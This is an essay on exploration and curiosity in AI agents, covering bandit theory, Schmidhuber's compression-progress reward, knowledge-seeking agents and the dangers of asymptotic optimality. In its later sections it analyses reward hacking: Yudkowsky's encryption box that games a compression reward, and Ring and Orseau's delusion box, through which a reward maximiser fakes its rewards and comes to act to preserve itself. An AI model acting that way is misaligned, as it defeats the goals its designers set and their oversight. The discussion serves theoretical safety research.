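Here r is the expected reward from arm a, o is what the agent sees after pulling it, and b′ is what it believes afterwards. A Bayes-optimal agent chooses the arm that gives this maximum. No term in the equation rewards information. The agent explores only because new beliefs can lead to better choices later, so it has no reason to explore on the last pull, when n is 1.

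The equation soon becomes too big to solve. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are about a million possible histories after ten steps and about 10³⁰ after fifty. In a bandit problem, many of these histories lead to the same beliefs, so a program can merge them. Merging helps much less when actions also change the agent's surroundings.

The statistician John Gittins found a shortcut for one family of problems. The agent gives each option a single number, called its Gittins index, and always chooses the option with the highest one. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain the index as a comparison between an uncertain option and an equivalent certain one. With two pulls left, for example, arm B is worth as much as an arm that always pays about 0.607, just enough to beat A. With ten pulls left, B is worth at least 0.76, although its average payout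 is still 0.5.

In Scully and Terenin's main example, you have one open box with a prize of 10 and two closed boxes that each cost 1 to open. One closed box contains 14 with probability one half, the other contains 18 with probability one fifth, and otherwise they are empty. You can open as many as you like but keep only one prize. If you could open just one more, the box that might hold 14 would be the better choice, because it improves your position by 1 on average, against 0.6 for the other. But if you can open both, it is better to start with the one that might hold 18, which brings the expected total to 11.4 instead of 11.3.

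Ranking the boxes by their index gives the right order. A box's index is the size of the prize you would already need to have for opening that box to stop being worth the cost. The index is 12 for the box that might hold 14 and 13 for the long shot, so you open the long shot first. If you already had a prize of 12.5, you would open the long shot and leave the other box shut. If you had 13.5, you would leave both shut and never learn what was inside.

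The index shortcut works only under strict conditions. In the classic versions, what you learn about one option can't change what you expect from another. Research rarely meets that condition, since a discovery about electricity, for example, also changes what chemists expect. Scully and Terenin report that the mathematician Tor Lattimore called the setting where the index works the "miraculous case", because in general the best policy is intractable to compute.

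### Cheap rules for exploring

Since the full calculation is usually infeasible, engineers use exploration heuristics. In the simplest, epsilon-greedy, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability, epsilon, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. With epsilon at 0.1, an agent facing our two arms picks B one time in twenty until it has some evidence about B. It has about a 60 per cent chance of never trying B in ten pulls.

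Under optimism, the agent treats each option as if it were as good as the evidence reasonably allows. It pulls an untried B because B might succeed with probability 0.9. If it considers any possibility with at least a 5 per cent chance reasonable, it will pull B again after one failure, when the chance that B is good is 10 per cent, but give up after two failures in a row, when the chance is about 1 per cent. Thompson sampling uses chance more cleverly than epsilon-greedy. On each turn, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. It pulls B 50 per cent of the time at first, 90 per cent after a success and 10 per cent after a failure.

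Optimism and Thompson sampling both explore less as the agent becomes more certain, which is roughly what the full calculation would recommend. But in these simple forms they take no account of how many pulls are left. On the very last pull, an optimistic agent that had never tried B would choose it, and a Thompson sampler would choose it half the time. Someone watching might take this for curiosity, because the agent has given up 0.1 for information it can never use. In fact the rule is only a rough substitute for a calculation, and here it gives the wrong answer. (Other agents acquire their exploration strategies through training, and in the theory of active inference every plan gets credit for its expected information gain, under the name epistemic value.)

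### Why a paperclip maximiser would study electromagnetism

If learning helps an agent reach its goal, the agent can pursue it for that reason alone. Yudkowsky uses this point in Arbital's entry on orthogonality to answer the objection that a paperclip maximiser without "pure curiosity" would neglect electromagnetism. In terms of the two arms, A is making paperclips by a known method and B is studying electromagnetism. If the maximiser has long enough to use what it learns, it will study first, because that plan produces more paperclips.

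An agent that wants knowledge only as a means to another goal can be almost as good at finding it as one that loves knowledge for its own sake. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* makes the parallel argument about resources, comparing an agent that wants to turn them into paperclips with one that wants to hoard them. Building an interstellar probe already involves a long chain of subgoals, down to laying rails for a cart of titanium, and each step has to avoid interfering with the goals above it. For an agent that can manage this, one more goal at the top of the chain adds little difficulty. Even if checking against that goal took 5 per cent more computation, the paperclip maximiser should accept it, because a subagent that used less computation but hoarded resources and never gave them back would be worse than useless. A subagent that loved knowledge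 for its own sake and never stopped studying would cause the same problem.

*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes a paperclip maximiser that would at first put a lot of resources into looking for better ways to gather materials and make paperclips. As the search turned up less, it would think less and manufacture more, repeating the best method it knew. Humans, by contrast, want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky thinks evolution may have given us this taste to make us explore, but he denies that it is the most efficient way of exploring.

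How soon the maximiser would settle into a routine depends on its world. If B could change from a bad arm to a good one without warning, an old failure would become less informative over time, and the agent would have reason to try B again. An agent with clever rivals, or with most of physics still to discover, might keep exploring for a very long time.

### Knowledge that nobody can price in advance

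The strongest reply to Yudkowsky is that real agents can't do these calculations. Good's theorem assumes that the agent can list the possible results of its experiment and say what each act would be worth after each result, which isn't possible in basic research. Number theory had very few practical uses for most of its history, but it now protects bank payments. An eighteenth-century mathematician could not have put a probability on that use, because nobody had the concepts needed to describe it. An agent would have skipped number theory if it pursued only knowledge with a foreseeable use, but would have studied it if it liked primes.

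The two arms show how a liking for novelty could make up for poor foresight. An agent that looks only one pull ahead always expects 0.6 from A and 0.5 from B, so it never tries B and earns 6.00 over ten pulls. If it gets a bonus of 0.15 the first time it pulls any arm it hasn't tried, B looks worth 0.65. The agent tries B, then keeps pulling whichever arm looks better. Its expected earnings, leaving out the bonus, rise to about 6.97. The perfect planner gets 7.04, so this crude intrinsic reward recovers nearly all of the earnings lost to short-sightedness.

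This is a serious argument for building something like curiosity into agents with limited foresight, and it weakens any defence of orthogonality that relies on ideal planners. Paul Christiano makes the point more generally in the discussion under Arbital's entry, saying that the case for orthogonality in agents with unlimited computing power "doesn't speak to efficiency".

But the bonus is justified because it raises the agent's ordinary reward. It must be the right size, and it does harm when only one pull is left, because it can then lead the agent to give up 0.1 for nothing. Like the designer in Armstrong's thought experiment, someone who cared only about paperclips would tune the bonus to produce more of them and shrink it as the agent's planning improved.

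The agent may not need a bonus. Research with no obvious use has often proved useful later, so the agent can set aside part of its budget for it, much as a government that wants economic growth may fund pure mathematics. The agent's estimate of the value of such research will be rough, and an agent that loves the subject might sometimes do better. For the reply to overturn the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that this shortfall is large and that no heuristic or research budget can make it up, and limited foresight doesn't establish either point.

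A small shortfall might not matter much in competition, either. In Christiano's toy model, two projects race to take over the world, and luck makes their productivity differ widely. A project with a 5 per cent productivity disadvantage still has about a 48 per cent chance of winning. The disadvantage matters more if the luck averages out over time or more projects join the race, but he calls such a loss "regrettable but far from catastrophic".

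Good's proof therefore gives nearly every goal-directed learner a reason to be curious, but only as a means to its other goals. Those goals limit the resources it should use to gain a piece of knowledge, and it should stop looking when nothing it could learn within that limit would change what it does. An agent whose only goal was knowledge would keep looking as long as there was anything left to learn, which brings its own dangers.

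## Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress

A bonus for trying a new arm can make up for an agent's short-sightedness, but it would also reward the agent for watching a screen of random dots, since every frame is new. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, has worked on intrinsic rewards since 1990. In his mature theory, an agent earns reward only when its model of the world improves, and he measures the improvement by the number of bits it saves.

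The theory uses bits because prediction and compression are closely related. Anyone who can predict a stream of data needs to store only where the prediction fails and what happened instead. The main example in *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) is Newton's law of gravity, which fits into short code and greatly shortens any record of falling apples. Einstein's theory shortened the record further by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions.

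### Four parts and a formula

Schmidhuber's later overview, *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010), lists four parts. A model predicts or compresses everything the agent has done and observed. A learning algorithm keeps improving the model. An intrinsic reward measures each improvement. A separate reward maximiser, an ordinary reinforcement learner, picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

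In its simplest form the reward is

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Here h is the agent's history so far, p_old is the model before learning and p_new is the model after it. C is the number of bits needed to encode the history with a given model, including the bits that describe the model itself. If those bits weren't counted, a model could contain a complete copy of the history and appear to encode it with no bits. Both models must encode the same history, because the bits needed for new data would otherwise obscure the reduction that came from learning.

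Suppose the history is a sequence of 1,000 bits, and one of three things is true of it.

- The agent has just discovered that the sequence is a 20-bit block repeated 50 times. It used to store all 1,000 bits. Now it stores the block and an instruction to repeat it, which takes another 20 bits, so the cost falls from 1,000 to 40 and the agent earns 960.
- The sequence is a record of coin flips. The agent studies it and finds nothing, the cost stays at 1,000, and the agent earns nothing.
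- The agent already knew about the repeating block. The cost was 40 and is still 40, so again the agent earns nothing.

Schmidhuber calls it boring to watch white noise, which is the second situation, or to always sit in a dark room, which is the third.

The reward depends on the learner as well as the data. The binary digits of π look like coin flips to a program that only counts how often each pattern occurs, so it would get no reward from them. A learner that searched through short programs might find one that computes π and get a large reward. Schmidhuber also gives a version of the measure that includes computing time, in which halving the time is worth one bit. An agent that had already reached 40 bits could then gain 2 more bits of reward by finding an equally short program that ran four times as fast.

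On a fixed history the rewards soon run out. An agent that compresses its history from 1,000 bits to 40 earns at most 960 in total, no matter how many steps it takes. To earn more, it needs new data that it doesn't yet understand but could. Schmidhuber's 2010 overview describes a room of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains a noise generator. The reward maximiser only has to learn to open the next unopened red box, so it can come to expect progress from a box it has never looked into.

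### From rewarding errors to rewarding progress

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, earned reward in proportion to their model's prediction errors. This assumed that a model with large errors was about to improve. The assumption fails for coin flips, which nobody learns to predict. An agent rewarded for errors would earn as much from coin flips as from the repeating block before it was discovered, and would keep earning reward from them after the block had become familiar. Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem. The same problem occurs when a pattern is real but too hard for the model, as π is for the program that counts.

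In 1991 Schmidhuber changed the reward from the predictor's error to its expected improvement. A second component learned to forecast how much the predictor would change. Noise produced large errors but didn't change the predictor much in the long run, and the second component could learn to forecast this. A 1995 version measured progress as information gain.

The 1997 version replaced the single learner with two competing ones. Each could propose an experiment, written as a small program, and bet on its outcome. If the other predicted a different outcome, they ran the program and the loser's stake went to the winner. The bets thus rewarded each learner for finding regularities that the other hadn't found yet.

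In PowerPlay, which Schmidhuber introduced in 2011, the agent invents its own problems. It searches through pairs of a new task and a change to its problem-solving program, starting with the simplest pairs. It accepts a pair if the old program cannot solve the new task but the changed program can, and the changed program still solves all the earlier tasks. It then searches for another pair. Solving an old task faster or with a shorter program counts as a new task, so the agent can make progress by improving compression. The agent needs no outside reward or teacher, and a task does not have to be useful to anyone to be accepted.

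### Guessing where progress will come from

All the rewards for progress have the practical drawback that the agent has to learn before it can measure how much it learned. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, therefore redefine interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from more effort, and ask whether past progress is a good guide to future progress.

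They conclude that recent progress predicts further progress. A learner might try more and more complex models of some data and occasionally find a breakthrough. Under two of the three priors they study, the chance of another breakthrough roughly halves with each bit of model complexity added since the last one. After ten extra bits without a breakthrough, the chance has fallen by a factor of about a thousand. The number and size of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter.

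How much further progress the learner should expect depends on its prior, which represents the kind of world it lives in. One prior favours short data, as if the data had been typed at random. Another favours data that a short program can produce, as if the program had been typed at random. If the current description of the data is still 100 bits longer than the complexity the learner has searched up to, expected progress is about 2,500 times greater under the second prior than under the first, though both amounts are tiny after a long stagnation. Under a third prior, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run, the learner should expect almost no further progress.

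These proofs involve running times that no physical computer could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple programming systems, about 2.3 billion programs in the largest case. Expected progress again fell as the time since the last breakthrough grew, though the third prior gave less pessimistic results than in theory. Although these results are about strings of bits rather than agents with desires, they imply that the benefit of this kind of curiosity depends on the world. Herrmann and Schmidhuber leave open how a world must be structured for progress to continue forever.

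### Beauty, jokes, art and science

Schmidhuber applies the theory well beyond robots, including to beauty. He holds that an observer comparing similar things finds the one it can encode in the fewest bits most beautiful, and that a thing is interesting while the observer is still learning to encode it in fewer bits. Someone who has seen many faces can store a typical face and encode each new one by its differences from it, so a face close to the typical one needs few bits and should look beautiful. The face stops being interesting once the observer can find no more regularities in it.

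On this account, a listener should likewise choose a song with a pattern they can learn quickly, rather than one they have just heard ten times in a row or one whose rhythm and harmony are completely strange to them. A joke connects familiar ideas through something they unexpectedly have in common, which makes them shorter to describe together than separately. Schmidhuber compares the laughter to the grin he noticed in the mirror whenever he got better at juggling. In his view, artists and scientists both look for new regularities, but scientists have to state theirs formally, while an artist's audience may feel the progress without being able to say what they have learned.

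These examples show that the theory can redescribe many pleasures after the fact, which is weak evidence for it. Schmidhuber proposed a better test in 2008. People would try to predict sequences of events with hidden patterns and rate how rewarding they found it. If he is right, the ratings should be highest when the predictions are improving fastest, and should fall to nothing when the predictions are perfect or have stopped improving. He also wanted brain studies to look for the source of the reward. (Psychologists have since studied learning progress in people.)

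An experiment that supports this theory specifically has to separate compression progress from novelty and complexity. For example, it could compare two melodies that are equally unfamiliar and complex, but one of which is much easier for a given listener to learn. Schmidhuber's theory implies that the listener should enjoy the easier one more at first and tire of it sooner. The experimenters would also have to decide in advance which pleasures count. Schmidhuber excludes pleasure that comes from external rewards, such as enjoying a song because it recalls a first kiss. This is reasonable, but it gives defenders of the theory an easy explanation for why someone still loves a song after five hundred hearings.

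A writer for The New Atlantis (2009), reporting live from one of Schmidhuber's talks, objected that finding the essence of things is only one part of intelligence, and that most creativity and humour do the opposite of stripping things down. Even if fractals lie behind a Jackson Pollock painting, the writer argued, people admire the painting and not the equations. Schmidhuber has a partial answer, because in his theory the reward comes from shortening a description, and a viewer who started with the equations would have nothing left to discover. This explains why the painting might be interesting for a while, but it doesn't show that compression accounts for most of what people get from it.

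Even if Schmidhuber's theory were fully confirmed in humans, it would show only that evolution gave people a reward for compression progress, not that a generally intelligent machine must have one.

### One kind of learner, or all of them?

In an earlier lecture, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, Schmidhuber (2007) postulates that intelligent agents "function or should function" in this way. This is both a hypothesis about how minds work and advice about how to build them, and the advice could be good even if the hypothesis were false.

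In 2008 Schmidhuber wrote that every intelligent system with future goals should be motivated to compress its history, "simply to improve its ability to plan ahead". This reason makes compression an instrumental goal. He grants that an ideal learner such as AIXI would work out for itself whether curiosity was useful in its environment and behave accordingly. But he argues for building the drive into real agents because they have limited computing power and may go a long time without any external reward, so learning from scratch that curiosity is worthwhile could take them far too long. He reports that intrinsic reward sped up the collection of external reward in several of his early systems.

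This argument, like the one for giving a bonus to a short-sighted agent, makes curiosity a designer's choice. It rests on Schmidhuber's explicit assumption that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent in the future. He says he is ignoring the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat".

Of the four parts, some kind of model and a way of improving it are close to what learning means, while the intrinsic reward is an addition. In Schmidhuber's formal description, the agent maximises a combination of external and intrinsic reward, such as their sum. A designer could set the intrinsic part to zero and base the external part on the number of paperclips, and the model, learning algorithm and maximiser would all still run. The agent might explore badly if paperclip rewards were rare, which is Schmidhuber's point, but it would still learn. If the designer reversed the sign of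 the intrinsic reward, the agent would prefer the dark room.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical self-improving program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite serves its utility function. He suggests compression progress as one possible utility function, but the design also works with others. It goes further than formulas for agents that cannot modify themselves, because it describes an agent that could redesign itself and would have no reason to abandon its goal. A real machine might hardly ever find the proofs it needed, but that would limit self-improvement by proof whatever the machine's goal.

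So the theory specifies one kind of learner and gives engineers a reason to build it. The easiest powerful learners to build may well have a reward like this, but that doesn't follow from the formula.

### A box that gives away its secrets

At the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, Schmidhuber proposed the gain in compression of sensory data over time as the best and most moral utility function for an AI. He expected it to lead to science and art. In the question session, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that such an AI would instead build devices that encrypt very regular streams of ones and zeros with randomly generated secret keys, then reveal the keys to the AI.

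Suppose such a box encrypts a million zeros with a random 128-bit key. To an agent without the key, the output looks like coin flips, so storing it takes a million bits. When the box then displays the key, the agent can replace the whole stream with the key, a program for the cipher and the instruction "a million zeros". If these take 2,000 bits, the agent earns a reward of 998,000 bits. On the next round it already has the program, so it needs little more than the new key and earns over 999,800 bits. The agent can repeat this for as long as the box runs. The keys have to be random and hidden inside the box because an agent that knew them in advance could predict the stream and would need almost no bits to store it.

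The arithmetic behind the objection is quite general. If each new piece of data adds its code length under the current model, the agent's total lifetime reward equals the sum of these code lengths on arrival minus the code length of all the data at the end. The agent therefore earns the most reward from data that look like pure noise when they arrive and later turn out to be trivial. Such data are uncommon in nature, but ciphers can produce them because they are designed to make simple messages look like noise.

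Schmidhuber intends the theory for observers with limited computing power. It therefore can't be defended by pointing out that a compressor with unlimited computing power could try every possible key and recognise the zeros before the box revealed anything. Such a compressor would find the shortest description of everything immediately and have no progress left to make.

Yudkowsky makes the general point in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), published in a conference volume that Schmidhuber co-edited. His example is the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's proposal to give machines a built-in desire for human happiness, which they would recognise from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky had suggested that such a machine might fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. Smiles usually accompany good outcomes, but they may stop doing so when something powerful tries to produce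 as many as possible. Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not mistake a molecular picture for a smile. That answer doesn't apply to the box, where the agent makes no mistake because it really does save the bits.

One possible reply within Schmidhuber's framework is that most of his agents would also have external rewards, so a robot with a job would have to weigh the box against its work. But this works only if other goals keep compression progress in check, and at the summit he was proposing compression progress as the goal. He also says that agents lose interest in data that would take too many resources to compress, but the box takes few resources to run and each key is easy to use.

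A more promising reply starts from his assumption that explaining the past helps with the future. The law of gravity does help, but a used key will never decode anything again. A designer could therefore reward only improvements that also help the agent predict data it hasn't seen. The first round with the box would still earn something, because it teaches the agent the cipher, but later keys would earn nothing. The agent could then build a box that uses each key for two streams and reveals it after the first. The designer would have to rule that out too, and then look for other tricks.

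The 2026 version of the theory still has this problem. Herrmann and Schmidhuber regard a new object as most interesting when it and the agent's stored experience make each other easier to describe, and a revealed key does this almost perfectly. They treat recent progress as the best sign of future progress, and a box that displays a new key every minute can always provide recent progress. They add that a mature agent would also use what it knows about different kinds of data, but such an agent would correctly learn that these boxes never stop producing compression progress.

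Physics would probably yield less compression progress than that. An agent that wanted compression progress above everything else might do some science to build better boxes and find the energy to run them, but it would be studying nature as a means to an end, much as a paperclip maximiser would.

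## Ideal agents whose only goal is knowledge

An agent that wants compression progress can get it from Yudkowsky's encryption box without learning much about the rest of the world. Other theorists have defined agents that want to find out which world they are in, and have proved theorems about what such agents would do. They made these agents by changing one part of AIXI, an ideal reward maximiser, so we can compare a mind that wants only knowledge with one that doesn't want knowledge for its own sake.

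### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. It is the Bayes-optimal agent for someone who assumes only that a computer program could simulate the environment. Every such program is a hypothesis, and shorter programs get more weight. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, writes the prior weight of an environment ν as

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces ν. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. After each observation, AIXI shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it. It then works out which plan has the highest expected reward, averaged over all the hypotheses, and takes that plan's first action. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

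*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence when the measure covers all computable environments and gives more weight to simpler ones. Like any Bayes-optimal agent, AIXI explores only to gain reward.

### Wanting surprise and wanting information

AIXI depends on someone else to define its rewards. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an agent that needs no externally defined rewards, because its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible.

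The agent's utility depends on ξ(h), where h is everything the agent has done and observed, and ξ(h) is the weighted average of the probabilities its hypotheses gave to those observations. The utility is −ξ(h) for the Square knowledge-seeking agent and −log ξ(h) for the Shannon version. Both therefore look for observations they consider unlikely.

Seeking unlikely observations makes sense in a deterministic world. If every hypothesis predicts exactly one result for each action, a result can seem uncertain only when the hypotheses predict different results, and seeing it will rule some of them out. In a world with real randomness, a result can also seem unlikely when every hypothesis implies that it is a matter of chance, so an agent that seeks unlikely observations will treat noise as information.

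Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this by rewarding the agent for information gain. They called the new agent KL-KSA, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the usual name for the divergence in the definition of information gain. The gain it expects from an action is

Σ w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ)

Here KL(ν ‖ ξ) measures how much hypothesis ν's prediction of the next observation differs from the average prediction. If all the hypotheses make the same prediction, every term is zero, even if that prediction is random noise.

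Suppose an agent can either watch a screen that shows eight random bits or open a box that contains a ball. It has two equally likely hypotheses. Both make the same predictions about the screen, but one predicts that the ball is red and the other that it is blue.

| Agent | Utility | Watching the screen | Opening the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | The reward it receives | 0 | 0, unless knowing the colour brings reward later |
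| Square | −ξ(h) | −0.004 | −0.5 |
| Shannon | −log₂ ξ(h) | 8 | 1 |
| KL-KSA | Information gain | 0 | 1 |

The Square and Shannon agents prefer the screen, while KL-KSA opens the box. Schmidhuber made a similar change when he switched from rewarding prediction errors to rewarding improvement in prediction.

Aslanides writes KL-KSA's utility as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. This can differ from the information gain after a particular observation, but the two have the same expected value before it is made, so an agent that plans ahead will choose the same actions with either.

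### What a knowledge seeker is sure to learn

A Bayesian reward maximiser like AIXI eventually learns how much reward its own policy brings, but it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that KL-KSA does learn to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

Suppose an agent whose only goal is knowledge starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, so it has 10 bits to gain in total. As long as the remaining hypotheses predict different results for some available action, the agent can expect to gain some of those bits by trying it. Once it expects to learn almost nothing more from any available action, the hypotheses it still considers plausible must predict nearly the same results for all of them, including the actions it will never take.

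An ideal agent whose only goal is knowledge cannot find out everything. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No experiment before Tuesday can refute it, and on Wednesday the agent could think of another hypothesis about the following week.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter also showed that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. One such trap would be a sealed room where every observation is the same whatever the agent does. An agent whose goal was to predict its observations correctly would succeed there forever, but a knowledge seeker gives the room no value because it has nothing more to learn there. This protects the agent only from traps it has reason to expect. If it isn't sure whether a door leads to a sealed room or a library, it might still open the door if it expects to learn more by doing so than by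 staying outside.

The 2011 agents have weaker guarantees. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states that the Shannon agent's policy eventually performs as well as the best possible one in any deterministic computable environment. In random environments, noise distracts it from telling its hypotheses apart.

### Knowledge seekers in a maze

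*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) tested simplified versions of these agents in small mazes. Most of the tests used a 10 × 10 grid with one dispenser tile that gave 100 units of reward with probability 0.75. The agent lost 1 unit for each step and 10 for bumping into a wall. It could see only which of its four sides had walls. To choose an action, it simulated 600 possible futures, each six steps long.

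When a maze contained a tile that produced random observations, the Square and Shannon agents got hooked on the noise and stopped exploring. KL-KSA explored normally. (Researchers have since run similar noisy-TV tests on neural networks.)

The differences also depended on what the agents already believed. In one set of runs, they knew the maze's layout but not where the dispenser was. Once they found it, they had nothing left to learn, but the dispenser still gave out reward at random. The Square and Shannon agents stayed to watch it, while KL-KSA wandered aimlessly. When the agents also had to learn the layout, KL-KSA explored far more than the other two. In one run, it came across the dispenser after 36 steps, ignored the reward, and had seen more than 90 per cent of the maze by step 440.

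The approximate version of AIXI mostly stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In a larger maze it stayed at a poor dispenser and never found a better one. In 2016, Aslanides had reported that in a maze whose layout the agents knew, the Square and Shannon agents earned considerably more reward than the AIXI approximation, although reward was not part of their goal. He had no good explanation. A partial explanation might be that the dispenser was the only source of noise they could find, so they stayed beside it. If it had given a reward every time, the rewards would have become predictable and the agents would have had no reason to stay.

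### The delusion box

An intelligent agent may learn to interfere with its own senses. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau modelled this with a delusion box, an imaginary device between the agent and the world that changes what the agent observes, using a program the agent writes. They asked what four ideal agents would do with it.

- A reward maximiser receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward at every step. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will start to do this by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.
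- An agent with a goal defined by its observations programs the box to show it the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
- An agent that wants to predict its observations has the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
- A knowledge seeker learns nothing from a program it wrote itself, and the box hides the world outside, so it mostly leaves the box alone.

In MIRI's interview with him, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explains that an agent cannot put new knowledge into its environment because it "already knows what it would introduce". (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI.)

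Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments rather than proofs. Their argument about the knowledge seeker covers a version that already knows its true environment, and concludes only that it will not use the box consistently. They expect the learning version to behave similarly. They used the Square agent, which noise can still fool. In the interview, Orseau admits that this agent might stare at an untuned television forever, and that one could call this self-delusion. A box with its own source of random numbers would attract the Square agent for the same reason, but would not attract KL-KSA.

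A reward maximiser that uses the delusion box can still reason about the world, because it can fake its reward and leave its other observations alone. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's code. Under reasonable conditions, an optimal reward maximiser with a delusion box then behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive, since it needs only to keep itself and its supply of fake rewards going. The knowledge seeker still investigates the world but becomes more cautious.

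### Is knowledge the only goal that an agent can't fake?

Orseau suggests in the interview, though he isn't sure, that knowledge seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent cannot satisfy by manipulating its environment. If he is right, designers would have a strong reason to make powerful agents curious.

But an agent can have a goal about the world rather than about its observations. Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of its environment. Suppose such an agent wants paperclips to exist. Before it programs the delusion box, its model predicts that it will see a million paperclips but that no more will exist than before, so it has no reason to use the box. This agent needs an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that a bad model also causes simpler problems. For example,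 an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair.

Another possible exception is the survival agent in Ring and Orseau's own paper, which wants its code to stay unchanged. Ring and Orseau think it would normally avoid the box because faked observations could hide threats to its code. Some environments could force it to use the box by altering its code if it didn't. Still, survival is a nontrivial goal, and it seems about as hard to satisfy with fake observations as the goal of gaining knowledge.

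Faking knowledge may also be easier for a physical agent than for an ideal one. KL-KSA remembers its whole history, but a robot that could erase its memory of chemistry might be rewarded repeatedly for relearning it, unless its designers found a way to reward each discovery only once.

I think Orseau identified a real advantage of knowledge over rewards that arrive through the senses, but the claim that knowledge is unique looks too strong. Even if it were true, an agent that faked its rewards would still be highly intelligent, but with a different goal.

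### When AIXI stops too soon

AIXI can miss out on reward because it explores only when exploring seems worthwhile. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two levers. The safe lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown time, then 1 on every pull. The agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the second lever will never give a reward, and it multiplies the value of reward by 0.9 for each step of delay.

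At the start, there is a 25 per cent chance that the second lever already works. Trying it has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the safe lever, so a Bayes-optimal agent explores. If it tries the second lever at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the lever will never work rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent returns to the safe lever permanently. If the second lever starts working at step 5,000, the agent will never find out, and will get half the reward it could on every later step.

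An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its policy eventually becomes as good as the best policy available from its situation at that point. The strong version requires the difference to shrink to zero, and the weak version requires this only of the average difference over time. AIXI meets neither standard. It can do even worse with a prior that makes disaster seem likely after any change of routine, because it may then keep to a mediocre routine forever and never test that belief.

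Tor Lattimore's BayesExp repairs this by adding curiosity to AIXI. As Leike and Hutter describe it, the agent calculates at each step how much information KL-KSA would expect to gain. If the amount is above a threshold, the agent acts like KL-KSA for a long burst. Otherwise it takes one step as a reward maximiser. The threshold falls towards zero, so the agent keeps returning to smaller and smaller uncertainties, such as the chance that the second lever now works. With a suitable prior, the information to be gained is limited, so the bursts become rarer and the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives Thompson sampling as another way to make up for AIXI's lack of exploration.

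BayesExp does not prove that a perfect reward maximiser needs curiosity, because AIXI would choose not to adopt its extra exploration. AIXI expects another pull of the second lever to reduce its total reward, and it may well be right, since the lever never gives a reward in most of the worlds it considers possible. BayesExp accepts a lower expected reward in return for a guarantee that covers even very unlikely worlds.

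### An agent that tries everything

Cohen and colleagues proved that this guarantee is dangerous. Their theorem applies to an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and so can't rule any of them out in advance. It also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings close to the maximum reward forever. Under these assumptions, every event the agent could conceivably cause, including its own destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible.

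An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation from which a computable plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its destruction becomes inaccessible, because an agent that can no longer find a way to destroy itself has usually lost much of its power to act. They compare this to a mental hospital taking away a patient's pens.

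The proof first shows that a strongly optimal agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it has jumped off a particular ledge ten times and decides never to do so again. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen so far, but in that environment the eleventh jump leads to heaven. The agent would fail to be optimal there, so it has to jump. The same reasoning applies after every later jump. If each jump has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is below 1 per cent, and over an unlimited number of jumps it falls to zero. For weakly optimal agents such as BayesExp, the theorem is that the event will either happen or stop being *regularly* accessible.

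One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't try it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

The theorem gives no estimate of how soon disaster would come, and a designer can sensibly choose not to require asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues think AIXI's decision to stop exploring looks reasonable given the risk of disaster. They propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own initiative. It sometimes lets a mentor, perhaps a human, choose its actions, and it does so more often when it expects to learn more from them. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its need for help approaches zero. Mentee uses expected information gain to decide when to explore through its mentor, but its goal is still reward.

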